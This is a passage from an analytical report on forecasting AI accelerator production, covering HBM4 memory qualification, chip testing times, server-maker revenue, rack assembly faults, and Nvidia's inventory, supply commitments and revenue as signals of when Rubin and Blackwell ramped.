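An HBM stack consists of thin memory dies on top of a base die, which handles the data traffic to the processor. The memory maker sends samples to the chip designer, who qualifies the memory by testing its speed, heat and reliability, both on its own and inside the accelerator package. In principle, volume production follows qualification.

In practice the steps overlap, because HBM4 takes more than six months to go from memory wafer to finished stack, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung cited by TrendForce. Nvidia planned to begin production shipments of Vera Rubin, the platform that combines Rubin with its Vera processor, in the fall of 2026. If shipments were to begin in late September at the earliest, and packaging begins eight weeks before a chip is sold, the first stacks had to be ready by late July and their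 wafers had to enter the factory by about late January. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed only in June that all the suppliers had qualified. So the memory makers must have started production at their own risk, and "mass production" in a memory announcement doesn't mean that the customer has approved the product.

Nvidia also made the test harder along the way. When it first announced Rubin, it wanted 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the whole accelerator, and by January 2026 it wanted 22, as Blocks and Files reported. Rubin's 288 gigabytes correspond to eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, and each stack has 2,048 data connections. The speed that each connection needs is therefore:

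22 terabytes per second × 8 bits ÷ (8 stacks × 2,048 connections) ≈ 10.7 gigabits per second

The industry standard for HBM4 is 8 gigabits per second. The original target was only about 6.3, but the second was above 8, so a stack that only just met the standard would no longer have passed.

### When HBM4 passed each step

SK Hynix was the first to ship 12-layer HBM4 samples, according to TechPowerUp's *SK hynix Ships World's First 12-Layer HBM4 Samples to Customers*. *Stack memory with 36 GByte per chip*, from heise online, dates the samples to March 2025. In September SK Hynix (2025) announced that it had finished developing HBM4 and prepared for mass production, and in October SK Hynix (2025) told investors that shipments would begin in the fourth quarter.

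Nvidia's certification tests then found circuit defects. SK Hynix sent revised chips in January 2026, according to Hankyung reporting cited in TweakTown's *SK hynix makes 'significant' progress in NVIDIA's extensive HBM4 tests*. Citing industry sources, Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* that mass-production shipments to Nvidia began at the end of June. In July, SK Hynix also said that mass shipments had started in the second quarter. In October, SK Hynix (2026) wrote that HBM4 shipments "began in earnest" in the third quarter.

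Samsung was already shipping samples in October 2025, according to Financial News (*"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue*, 2025). On 12 February 2026, Samsung (2026) announced that it had begun mass production and shipped commercial products without any redesigns. In March, Micron (2026) announced that in the first quarter it had begun volume shipments of memory designed for Vera Rubin. On 5 June, Huang said that all three companies had completed qualification and begun production (Kim and Lee, *Jensen Huang*, 2026).

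The table measures these dates against Nvidia's plan for the fall, which runs from late September to late December.

| HBM4 milestone | Date | Months before planned Rubin shipments |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix ships 12-layer samples | March 2025 | 18–21 |
| SK Hynix announces that it is ready for mass production | September 2025 | 12–15 |
| Samsung announces mass production | February 2026 | 7–10 |
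| Huang confirms that all three suppliers have qualified | June 2026 | 3.5–6.5 |
| SK Hynix begins mass-production shipments to Nvidia | end of June 2026 | 3–6 |

The last two milestones are the most useful for dating a ramp, because they come after the customer's approval. The earlier ones are easy to misread. Within a year, SK Hynix described HBM4 as about to ship (October 2025), in mass production (February 2026), in mass shipment (the second quarter) and shipping in earnest (the third quarter). A forecaster who added two months for packaging to the first of these dates would have expected finished Rubin chips in early 2026. Tsai and Hsiao gave a much better indication in December 2025, when they reported second-hand in *SK Hynix reportedly delays HBM4 mass production* that the company had moved mass production from the end of the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

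Reports about Samsung conflicted for weeks. In late January 2026, Reuters reported that Samsung had met Nvidia's speed requirement and would ship in February, while Bloomberg reported that Samsung was close to certification but had no shipping agreement yet. After Samsung's announcement, The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Asked for Faster Delivery... Samsung Was Already Ready* reported that Samsung had passed qualification. A day after the announcement, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) reported that all three suppliers were still in the final stage of validation and forecast that they would finish by the second quarter. Samsung's announcement didn't name the customers, so Samsung could have shipped commercial products before Nvidia's final approval. TrendForce's date turned out to be right for the three suppliers as a group.

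Memory samples give the earliest evidence of volume production. SK Hynix delivered samples of the next version, HBM4E, in the first half of 2026, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). If the interval of 18 to 21 months holds again, production shipments of accelerators with HBM4E would begin between mid-2027 and March 2028. But I wouldn't put much weight on the interval from a single generation, especially one in which the customer raised its requirements.

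### What a repeated qualification does to the dates

SK Hynix began mass-production shipments about five months after sending its revised chips. That is slightly less than the full production time for HBM4, so the company probably started some wafers before the results came in. A fault that a designer finds at this stage can therefore easily delay a supplier by half a year.

A delay in qualifying one supplier's memory need not delay the accelerator by half a year. Samsung and Micron were shipping HBM4 in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia still planned to release Rubin in the second half of the year. Previous generations were similar. Samsung had trouble getting Nvidia's approval for HBM3, and SK Hynix took most of Nvidia's demand as a result, according to SamMobile (2026). Samsung did not confirm that it was supplying Nvidia with HBM3E until October 2025, about ten months after the first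 Blackwell shipments. The start of shipments depends mostly on when the first supplier qualifies, but to predict volume, a forecaster also needs to know whether the largest supplier has passed.

Forecasts for Rubin show the effect on volume. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (April 2026) raised Blackwell's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 61% to 71%. TrendForce's memory site, DRAMeXchange, reported that the same forecast cut Rubin's share from 29% to 22% and growth in total high-end shipments from 26.8% to about 26%. Together, these cuts imply about 25% fewer Rubin shipments than previously forecast. TrendForce gave the time needed for HBM4 validation as one reason, but also named new networking parts, much higher power consumption and liquid cooling.

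A few days later, ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 올해 HBM4 물량 하향 조정...HBM3E 등 확대* (2026) reported that SK Hynix planned to cut its 2026 shipments of HBM4 to Nvidia by 20–30%, from about 6 billion gigabits. At 288 gigabytes per accelerator, that would reduce the number of Rubins supplied from 2.6 million to 1.8–2.1 million. The cut matches TrendForce's almost exactly, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the article quoted TrendForce's forecast and its sources said that SK Hynix was reducing HBM4 because Nvidia was having trouble with Rubin. A memory maker's lower shipments can therefore result from a problem in the rack.

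Those quantities also suggest that HBM4 was not the only limit on Rubin, and perhaps not the main one. DIGITIMES's forecasts imply about 7.7 million Nvidia accelerators in 2026, and Rubin's 22% share of that is 1.7 million. SK Hynix's reduced plan would supply enough HBM4 for those Rubins even without Samsung and Micron. The comparison is rough because memory shipped in November and December, which would be the largest months of a ramp, goes into accelerators sold in 2027.

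A supplier can also qualify because the customer relaxes its requirements. In February 2026, DonanımHaber's *Nvidia, Vera Rubin GPU'lar için beklentileri düşürdü* relayed a claim that Nvidia had lowered the required HBM4 speed because it might not get enough supply otherwise. The article also predicted that Micron would be left out of the first phase of supply, but Micron announced volume shipments a month later. If the speed claim is right, a supplier's qualification is good evidence that Rubin can ship, but weaker evidence that it will ship with the performance Nvidia had planned.

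### Why HBM became the tightest input in 2025

Memory became the main constraint in 2025 as TSMC added packaging lines. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of the year. Nvidia's share of total use rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to more than 75% at the end of 2025.

The main reason is that each new accelerator needed much more memory. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200, so the same amount of memory supplies only about half as many chips. Google's TPU v7 followed the same trend. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

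Epoch AI also cites the collapse of Chinese demand. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, before new US export controls closed that market. The loss of that market helps explain why the four designers' share rose, but it would normally make stacks easier to get. The stacks sent to China cost about $200 each ($1.4 billion for 7 million), so they were probably older types that Blackwell couldn't use. A high share is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage than the reports that all three suppliers had sold out and that customers were offering to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

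By October 2026 the shortage had worsened. SK Hynix told analysts that its memory was effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That claim includes volumes still under discussion, but signed long-term agreements cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix also said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, as 董 (2026) reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

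Supply was still growing quickly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Samsung's HBM4 sales would triple between the second and third quarters, and SK Hynix expected its HBM4 shipments to pass those of HBM3E in the fourth. The shift at SK Hynix is a useful sign that memory supply has moved to the new generation, though some of that HBM4 goes to AMD and other designers.

Customers have responded to the shortage by asking for shorter stacks. 董 reports that SK Hynix confirmed the practice without naming the customers, and that press reports named Nvidia. An eight-layer stack needs a third fewer memory dies than a twelve-layer one, so the same dies could fill 50% more stacks. If Nvidia uses shorter stacks, a forecaster who divides the HBM supply by 288 gigabytes per Rubin would underestimate how many accelerators it can build, because each would have less memory.

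### Wafer test, final test and system test

Accelerators go through three main kinds of test. In wafer test, before the wafer is cut up, a machine touches fine needles to the contacts of each die and runs electrical signals through the die. This keeps bad dies out of expensive packages. Final test repeats the process on the finished package, usually at controlled temperatures. In system test, the package sits on a board like the one in a server and runs real software, which finds faults that short signal patterns miss.

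Doug Lefever, the chief executive of Advantest, a large Japanese maker of test machines, estimated that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper (Shilov, *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper*). Each unit goes through dozens of tests on different tools, and the factory tests the package several times as it adds the parts. Blackwell has two logic dies with 104 billion transistors each, while Hopper has one with 80 billion. Lefever has an interest in long test times, but the estimate is plausible because Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors and a more complex package. Tom's Hardware later reported that Rubin could take up to seven times as long to test, presumably also compared with Hopper.

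Longer tests reduce the output of a fixed number of machines in direct proportion:

packages tested per month = test positions × minutes per month × utilisation ÷ minutes per package

The best public figure for test time comes from an investor's newsletter. Wing VC's *The Chip Testing Bottleneck* gives 30 to 60 seconds for a phone chip and well over 20 minutes for a Blackwell-class accelerator. The table uses 20 minutes for Blackwell and scales that figure for the other generations. It assumes each test position holds one package and is busy 90% of the time, and it uses the earlier estimate of 459,000 Blackwells a month at the end of 2025.

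| Generation | Minutes per package | Packages per position per month | Positions for 459,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5–7 | 5,800–7,800 | 59–79 |
| Blackwell | 20 | 1,940 | 236 |
| Rubin | 35–47 | 830–1,110 | 413–551 |

The true numbers are higher because each of the three kinds of test needs its own machines. The ratios are more reliable. If a company moved all of its Blackwell testers to Rubin, they could test only 43–57% as many chips. The extra half hour of testing doesn't noticeably delay the first Rubins, so test time is weak evidence of when production shipments begin. It does affect how quickly output can rise afterwards.

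Orders for testers should come before that rise. If testers take as long to arrive as packaging tools, now up to eight months, and another month or two to install, they would be ordered up to about ten months before the additional chips appear. Advantest and Teradyne dominate the tester market, so their orders cover most of the industry.

A large increase in tester orders wouldn't show that more accelerators were coming. If Rubin takes twice as long to test as Blackwell, Nvidia's suppliers need twice as many testers to test the same number of chips. The machines also test central processors, networking chips and other companies' accelerators. Output can also rise without new orders, because test time per chip can fall as engineers learn which tests they can safely drop.

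A recent case from the memory industry shows how ambiguous tool orders can be. In October 2026, *SK海力士HBM4后道设备订单推迟至明年，扩产节奏低于预期* (张) relayed a Korean report that some of SK Hynix's orders for HBM4 back-end equipment (the tools for stacking, packaging and testing) had slipped from the second half of 2026 to 2027. Some observers suspected a technical problem with HBM4. One industry source said SK Hynix had shifted part of its investment to ordinary memory, whose price was rising. An analyst at Daishin Securities thought the worries about quality were excessive. Later that month, SK Hynix said it would bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of the year to make more HBM4. This plan makes a serious fault less likely, but the delayed orders could still mean slower growth in 2027.

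### Monthly revenue of Taiwanese server makers

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the next month. The rule covers most of the companies that build Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's announcement of the Vera Rubin ramp names seven Taiwanese manufacturers: ASUS, Foxconn, Gigabyte, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn.

Server makers' monthly revenue figures lag production shipments. A server maker normally records revenue when it ships a board or rack, at about the same time as Nvidia's own sale or some weeks later, and publishes the figure 10 to 40 days after that. The figures still come out sooner than Nvidia's quarterly results. If racks began to ship in large numbers in September, server makers would publish the revenue by 10 October, while Nvidia's quarter runs until late October and its results follow about a month later.

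Server makers' revenue figures can mislead. Foxconn's published total includes iPhones, so a rise in September may have nothing to do with AI. Revenue also depends on who buys the accelerators. If a rack contains $3 million of accelerators and $1 million of everything else, a server maker that buys the accelerators and resells them records $4 million. If its customer buys them from Nvidia and supplies them for assembly, the server maker records $1 million for the same rack. A change in who buys the accelerators under one large contract could therefore make revenue rise or fall sharply even if the number of racks stayed the same.

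Revenue may also dip just before a new generation arrives, because customers stop ordering the old one before the new one is ready. Lee (2026) reports in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* that, in June 2026, suppliers of Nvidia servers expected the product transition to end in the second quarter and business to pick up from the third. A month of weak revenue that spring would have been consistent with either that schedule or a delay to Rubin.

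Executives' statements about named products are more specific than revenue figures and come earlier. Quanta pointed to August 2026 for its first Rubin racks, one to four months before the production shipments that Nvidia planned for the fall. An accelerator for a mid-August rack had to enter packaging by about mid-June, but SK Hynix began mass-production shipments of memory to Nvidia only at the end of that month. The first racks would therefore have needed memory from Samsung or Micron, or early stacks from SK Hynix, which was possible but suggests small numbers. First racks may also go to customers for testing, so a forecaster should treat such a date as the earliest possible start of production shipments and expect volume some months later.

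### Why finished chips can wait for racks

Chips can be ready well before the machines they belong in, as happened with Blackwell's GB200 NVL72 rack. When server makers began building these racks in late 2024, early units overheated, leaked coolant and had faulty connections between chips. These faults delayed volume shipments until spring 2025, although Blackwell chips had been on sale since the end of 2024.

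The rack is harder to build than a traditional server with eight accelerators because all 72 GPUs have to work together. If each GPU, with its cables and cooling, had a 0.5% chance of a fault that appears only in the assembled machine, a server with eight would pass its first test 96% of the time and a rack with 72 only 70% of the time. With a 1% chance, the rack would pass 48% of the time. A failed rack also keeps its working GPUs out of use until someone finds the fault.

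None of the earlier signals would have revealed the problem, because TSMC's revenue, the packaging lines and the memory shipments could all look healthy while chips piled up at the server makers. So could Nvidia's sales, if it had sold the boards before assembly. If Nvidia sold 150,000 accelerators a month and racks ran two months late, 300,000 accelerators, enough for about 4,200 racks, would be sold but not running.

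Rubin's racks carry some of the same risk. In April, TrendForce gave new networking parts, higher power consumption and liquid cooling as reasons for fewer Rubin shipments, and these are mostly board and rack issues. Server makers have more experience with liquid-cooled racks than they had in 2024, so the delay may well be shorter this time. Forecasts of usable computing power should still allow a month or two between the first production shipments and large numbers of working racks.

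## Inventory, supply commitments and revenue in chip designers' accounts

The chip designer pays for the wafers, packaging and memory, so its quarterly accounts cover most of the path from the first order to the final sale. Nvidia's accounts are the most useful because the company sells its accelerators to other companies and has to report its supply commitments, inventory and revenue. But few of the figures are for a specific chip, and they come out three to five weeks after the quarter ends.

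### What the accounts record at each stage

| Item | What it covers | When, relative to the sale of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Supply commitments | Promises to buy wafers, packaging, memory and other parts | About a year before, or several years for some memory |
| Raw materials | Memory, substrates and other parts in stock | From some weeks before packaging |
| Work in process | Chips between the arrival of the logic die and the final test | From about 10 weeks before |
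| Finished goods | Complete products that the designer hasn't sold | Usually less than a quarter before |
| Revenue | Products sold | At the sale |

Wafers still in TSMC's factory count as TSMC's inventory, so a new chip can spend about its first 17 weeks in production without adding to Nvidia's work in process. By the time Nvidia publishes its inventory for a quarter, even the newest logic dies included in it may be only about six weeks from sale.

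### From Nvidia's inventory to a number of chips

In late January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI used these balances to estimate how many accelerators Nvidia had started but not yet sold. It needed the estimate because chips sold in early 2026 had used wafers and packaging in late 2025, and Nvidia hadn't yet reported those sales.

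Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its inventory is for AI accelerators. Epoch AI assumes 70–80%, which is the GPU share of Nvidia's revenue. At 75%, accelerators account for $6.6 billion of work in process. The true share may be lower, because companies value inventory at cost and accelerators probably earn higher margins than Nvidia's other products.

Converting the dollar value of inventory into a number of chips requires an estimate of what each chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates $6,400 for a B200, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300, and assumes that 80% of the work in process was the newer B300. A B300 has 96 gigabytes more memory, which adds about $1,440 at $15 per gigabyte. The average finished chip would then cost about $7,550.

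Not all of the unfinished chips have cost that much yet. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of them had reached packaging, where they receive their memory. The other 30% were logic dies waiting for testing or cutting, which cost only about $700 per accelerator if a $17,500 wafer supplies 25 two-die packages. The calculation is:

chips in process = $6.6 billion ÷ (0.7 × $7,550 + 0.3 × $700) ≈ 1.2 million

About 840,000 of these chips had reached packaging. The estimate runs from 650,000 to 1.06 million using Epoch AI's ranges for the GPU share, the packaged share and the B200's cost, and a memory price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Applying the 70% to the dollars instead of the chips would wrongly give about 610,000.

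Epoch AI chose a 70% share because the roughly eight weeks from packaging onwards make up more than two-thirds of a chip's time in process. Using 55% or 82% instead changes the number of packaged chips only to about 810,000 or 860,000, because chips that already have their memory account for nearly all of the money.

The result also fits the earlier packaging-capacity estimate of 459,000 Blackwells a month, which comes to about 850,000 over eight weeks. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because the packaging estimate used Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's share, which depends partly on the same inventory.

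The dates are less reliable than the count. Epoch AI assigns all the work in process to the last quarter of 2025, although Nvidia's fiscal year ended almost four weeks into January. It acknowledges that this may overstate that quarter's total. If chips enter packaging at a steady rate and stay in process for eight weeks, about 45% of the packaged chips, or 375,000, entered packaging in January.

The method can't detect a new generation of chips either. Epoch AI assumed an 80% share for the B300 based on sales, where the B300 had already reached 63%. If a tenth of the work in process had been early Rubin chips, the inventory figures would have looked the same.

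### Inventory before Rubin

The balance between finished and unfinished stock gives a better indication of a transition than total inventory does.

| Date | Total inventory | Raw materials and work in process | Finished goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $15 billion | $6.3 billion (42%) | $8.7 billion |
| January 2026 | $21.4 billion | $12.6 billion (59%) | $8.8 billion |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | $24.6 billion (78%) | $7.0 billion |

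The shares for the two July dates come from *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026). Unfinished stock almost quadrupled in a year, while finished stock fell by about a fifth. A company about to launch a product would show this pattern, and Vera Rubin shipments began in early August (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*), only a week or two after the July balance date. Nvidia didn't publish the balance until late August, so it couldn't be used to predict the first shipment, but it did suggest that many more would follow.

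Total inventory was a weaker signal. Nvidia's rose 22%, from $25.8 billion in April to $31.6 billion in July, and its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributed the rise to preparation for Vera Rubin. But the cost of the products Nvidia sold rose 18% in the same quarter, so most of the inventory increase could have come from the growth of the business.

Inventory does not rise at a fixed interval before a chip launches. Nvidia's inventory rose from $11 billion to $15 billion in the quarter to July 2025, and S&P Global (2025) reported that management said the increase was supporting the ramp of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell had already been on sale for more than half a year. Higher memory prices also raise the value of raw materials and work in process without adding any chips. Hsiao attributes part of the 2026 pattern to Nvidia's early purchases of scarce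 memory.

### Supply commitments of $390 billion

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. They normally cover wafers and packaging from TSMC and HBM from the memory makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). The $160 billion in the title is the total increase from April to July, which Nvidia said was "primarily" for memory, so the memory portion was probably somewhat smaller.

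The July schedules below come from Nvidia, and the October ones come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Fiscal 2028 runs from about February 2027 to January 2028.

| Due in | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion | −$23 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion | +$116 billion |
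| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion | +$4 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion | +$14 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion | +$111 billion |

Nvidia said the latest increase was "primarily related to the multi-year procurement of memory supply", as quoted in finanzen.at's *Nvidia Just Raised Its Supply Commitments to $390 Billion, Mostly for Memory* (2026). But in the schedule, fiscal 2028 alone accounts for slightly more than the whole net increase.

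The commitments are good evidence of how much Nvidia plans to sell in fiscal 2028. Its revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and its forecast for the fourth total about $424 billion. Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, to about $741 billion, with a gross margin of 72–73%, which implies costs of $200–208 billion. It has already committed to buy $203 billion of supplies for that year. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because some of the supplies will go into chips sold in fiscal 2029 and some costs aren't purchases from suppliers. But Nvidia would be unlikely to commit this much if it expected to sell far less.

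The same $203 billion is very weak evidence of when any one chip will arrive. Nvidia gives the total for a 12-month period and doesn't break it down by memory type or accelerator. If Rubin's successor slipped from the middle of fiscal 2028 to the end, Nvidia could use much of the memory in more Rubins, and the commitment might not change. A multiyear contract also enters the total on the day Nvidia signs it, however far away the deliveries are. And if memory costs 30% more, a commitment to buy the same number of gigabytes is 30% larger in dollars.

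Earlier increases in Nvidia's supply commitments and inventory were no better at distinguishing between chip generations. In the quarter to October 2025, supply commitments rose by 63% and inventory by 32%, according to the call summary in Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled over the following year, so these increases were a good sign of volume. But most of that revenue came from Blackwell, and Rubin contributed only in the last of the four quarters.

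The supply commitments due soonest are the most useful for dating volume production. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, with a gross margin of 71–72%, which implies a cost of revenue of about $37 billion. Commitments of $69 billion fall due in the same quarter. Unless much of the difference is prepayments or fees for capacity, inventory should rise sharply by January. If it doesn't, suppliers may be delivering late.

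Forecasters should also leave out commitments unrelated to making chips. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, including cloud services and data-centre leases, which rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the October quarter, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

### Gross margin and write-downs

A new chip usually lowers its designer's gross margin at first, as a new process node does for a foundry. More chips fail, and suppliers charge more for unfamiliar parts. The transition can also force the designer to write down old stock, which means reducing its value in the accounts because the designer no longer expects to sell it for what it cost.

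Nvidia's gross margin rose during the Blackwell ramp, from about 60% in the quarter to April 2025 to 72.4% in the July quarter and 73.4% in the October quarter. The April figure was low mostly because Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a weaker Hopper chip made for China, after the US government restricted its sale. Without that charge, the margin would have risen only from about 71% to 73.4%, which still fits a maturing product.

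Nvidia's margin hardly changed with Rubin. Nvidia reported a margin of 75.0% in the quarter before production shipments began and 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, although Rubin already made up about 17% of revenue by then. Nvidia had forecast 74%.

The larger fall is due in the following quarter, and Nvidia gave a different reason for it. In August its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, attributed the fall to "extreme pricing conditions" for memory and said the margin would bottom out at 71–72%, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'; Sees Margins Falling To 71%* (2026). On the November call, she said Nvidia had absorbed higher costs to honour orders already accepted at agreed prices and would introduce new prices in fiscal 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. The forecast was unchanged from August, as NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* noted,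 so it was not a sign that Nvidia had discovered a new problem with Rubin that autumn.

Higher memory prices alone could plausibly explain the fall in Nvidia's gross margin. A drop from 74.8% to 71.5% costs $4.3 billion on revenue of $130 billion. If Nvidia sells 2.3 million accelerators in the quarter, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, a price increase of about $6.50 per gigabyte would account for the full $4.3 billion. That is one-third to two-thirds of the usual price, which Epoch AI puts at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Lower yields on Rubin may also contribute, but Nvidia hasn't published how much.

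Write-downs have been just as hard to connect with a production ramp. Nvidia's inventory provisions were $3.6 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, up from $876 million a year earlier, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Most of the increase must have come from the H20. In the quarter to October 2025, when the B300 was replacing the B200, provisions were only $378 million, up from $322 million a year earlier.

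### Revenue by generation

Revenue is the firmest confirmation of volume production because it means a customer has bought the chips. Nvidia reports revenue for data centres as a whole, and its executives usually comment on each generation when presenting the results, but the details they give change from quarter to quarter. In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, about a third of its data-centre total. For the next quarter, it instead reported Blackwell's share of data-centre compute revenue, which excludes networking, as nearly 70%. Later in the year it described the B300's share of Blackwell.

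Epoch AI converts these statements into chips with a simple formula:

chips sold = compute revenue × generation's share ÷ average price

The $11 billion for the first Blackwell quarter is revenue from that generation alone. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, it corresponds to about 260,000–330,000 Blackwells. De Vries-Gao's packaging method gave 301,000 for 2024, which falls within this range. However, the number packaged in 2024 was probably higher than the number sold by the end of January, because most chips packaged in December would have been sold later.

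Nvidia has provided one good test of the method. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Huang counted the two dies in each Blackwell separately, so the 6 million Blackwells are 3 million accelerators. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, even though it draws on several quarters of fairly specific statements. Epoch AI suggests that the prices it assumed may be too high or that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

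The method has become harder to apply. In its commentary for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia divides data-centre revenue by type of customer rather than into compute and networking, so a forecaster has to estimate the networking share first.

Revenue figures also come too late to help forecast volume production, though they can confirm a forecast. Rubin shipments began in early August 2026, but Nvidia did not publish its first quarter of Rubin revenue, nearly $20 billion, until 17 November. Assuming the usual 27 weeks from wafer start to sale, most of the wafers for those chips had entered TSMC's factory at least seven months before that date.

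The length of the quarter can distort the growth rate too. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 is 12% higher than the quarter before, but the quarter is a week longer. Revenue per week would rise about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

### Stock made for China

Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers, according to Reuters reporting cited by Epoch AI. At a production cost of $3,480 each, they account for about $2.45 billion of Nvidia's $8.8 billion in finished goods. If GPUs made up three-quarters of finished goods, the remaining GPU inventory was equivalent to about 555,000 Blackwells. A forecaster who assumed that all the GPUs in stock were Blackwells would have estimated about 880,000, and might have concluded that Nvidia was having trouble selling them.

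Revenue is an incomplete record of production, because the same chips used wafers, packaging and memory during 2025 without adding to sales. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45% of them in the third quarter of the year, when Blackwell already dominated sales. Hopper revenue was only about $2 billion in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, so anyone relying on revenue would have thought that Hopper production had almost stopped.

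Selling the stock would create the opposite error. At about $25,600 each, 700,000 H200s would bring in almost $18 billion. If Nvidia had sold them all in the quarter to October 2026, Rubin's share of revenue would have been 15% instead of 17%, with no change in Rubin production. So far this hasn't happened. Hopper sales to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, which is at most about 35,000 chips at that price. Nvidia assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecasts, and the US government introduced new export controls in November.

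A charge for unsold stock can overstate how many chips were made. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of H20 inventory covered 600,000–700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. Nvidia's total H20 charge was $4.5 billion, but the rest presumably covered parts and orders that it could no longer use. Dividing the full charge by the cost of a chip would give 1.4–1.7 million H20s, most of which were never made.

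### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD reports inventory in the same categories as Nvidia, but accelerators are a much smaller part of its business. Epoch AI assumes that they make up 15% to 70% of AMD's inventory, which would be about $0.4 billion to $1.75 billion of the $2.5 billion of finished goods AMD held in March 2026. AMD's finished goods had doubled during 2025. AMD may have been preparing for a launch, but unsold older chips may be a better explanation, because demand for its MI325X was weaker than expected and export controls had disrupted sales of its MI308X.

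Google's and Amazon's inventories reveal almost nothing about their accelerators. Broadcom orders TPUs from TSMC and sells them to Google, so unfinished TPUs don't appear in Google's accounts. Amazon also relies on outside partners for manufacturing and packaging. Both companies install most of the chips in their own data centres and include the cost in capital spending, which also covers buildings and Nvidia servers.

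For Google, the best substitute is Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026, with about 40% coming from networking. That leaves $6.42 billion for custom chips, of which Epoch AI assigns 85%, or $5.46 billion, to Google. The resulting estimate is about 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. A supplier's forecast is useful because it comes out before the chips are sold. But the split between TPU generations is very uncertain, and Epoch AI's interval for the older TPU v6e alone runs from 29,000 to 229,000.

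Epoch AI extrapolated from Trainium2's growth through 2025 to estimate Amazon's volume for the first quarter of 2026 at about 390,000 chips, give or take 30%. It counted all of them as Trainium2, although some Trainium3 production had already begun. This kind of estimate can be reasonably good for total volume, but it can't show when Amazon moved from one generation to the next.

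## Company statements and leaked reports on Blackwell and Rubin, checked against shipments

Nvidia's financial results confirm a new chip's ramp only after it has happened. Its executives start talking about a chip well over a year before the first sale, and journalists and analysts publish what suppliers and customers tell them in private. Unlike equipment orders or foundry revenue, these statements and leaks usually name the chip. Blackwell and Rubin have both shipped in volume, so we can check the earlier claims against what happened.

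Readers often misdate these statements because Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters. The fourth quarter of its fiscal 2025, for example, ran from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025. When Nvidia forecast Blackwell revenue for that quarter, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024) treated that quarter as the last quarter of 2024. That reading leaves out almost four weeks of January, when a new chip's sales would be growing fastest.

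### Blackwell

In its May 2024 results, Nvidia (2024) quoted Huang as saying that Blackwell was "in full production". In the next quarter's release, it quoted him as saying only that samples were shipping to partners and customers.

| Date | Statement or event | Stage Blackwell had reached |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Huang: "in full production", with production shipments to start in the second quarter | Customer samples just shipped or about to ship |
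| 29 April to 28 July 2024 | Nvidia ships samples to customers | Engineering samples |
| Early August 2024 | The Information reports a delay of three months or more | Mask change under way or recently finished |
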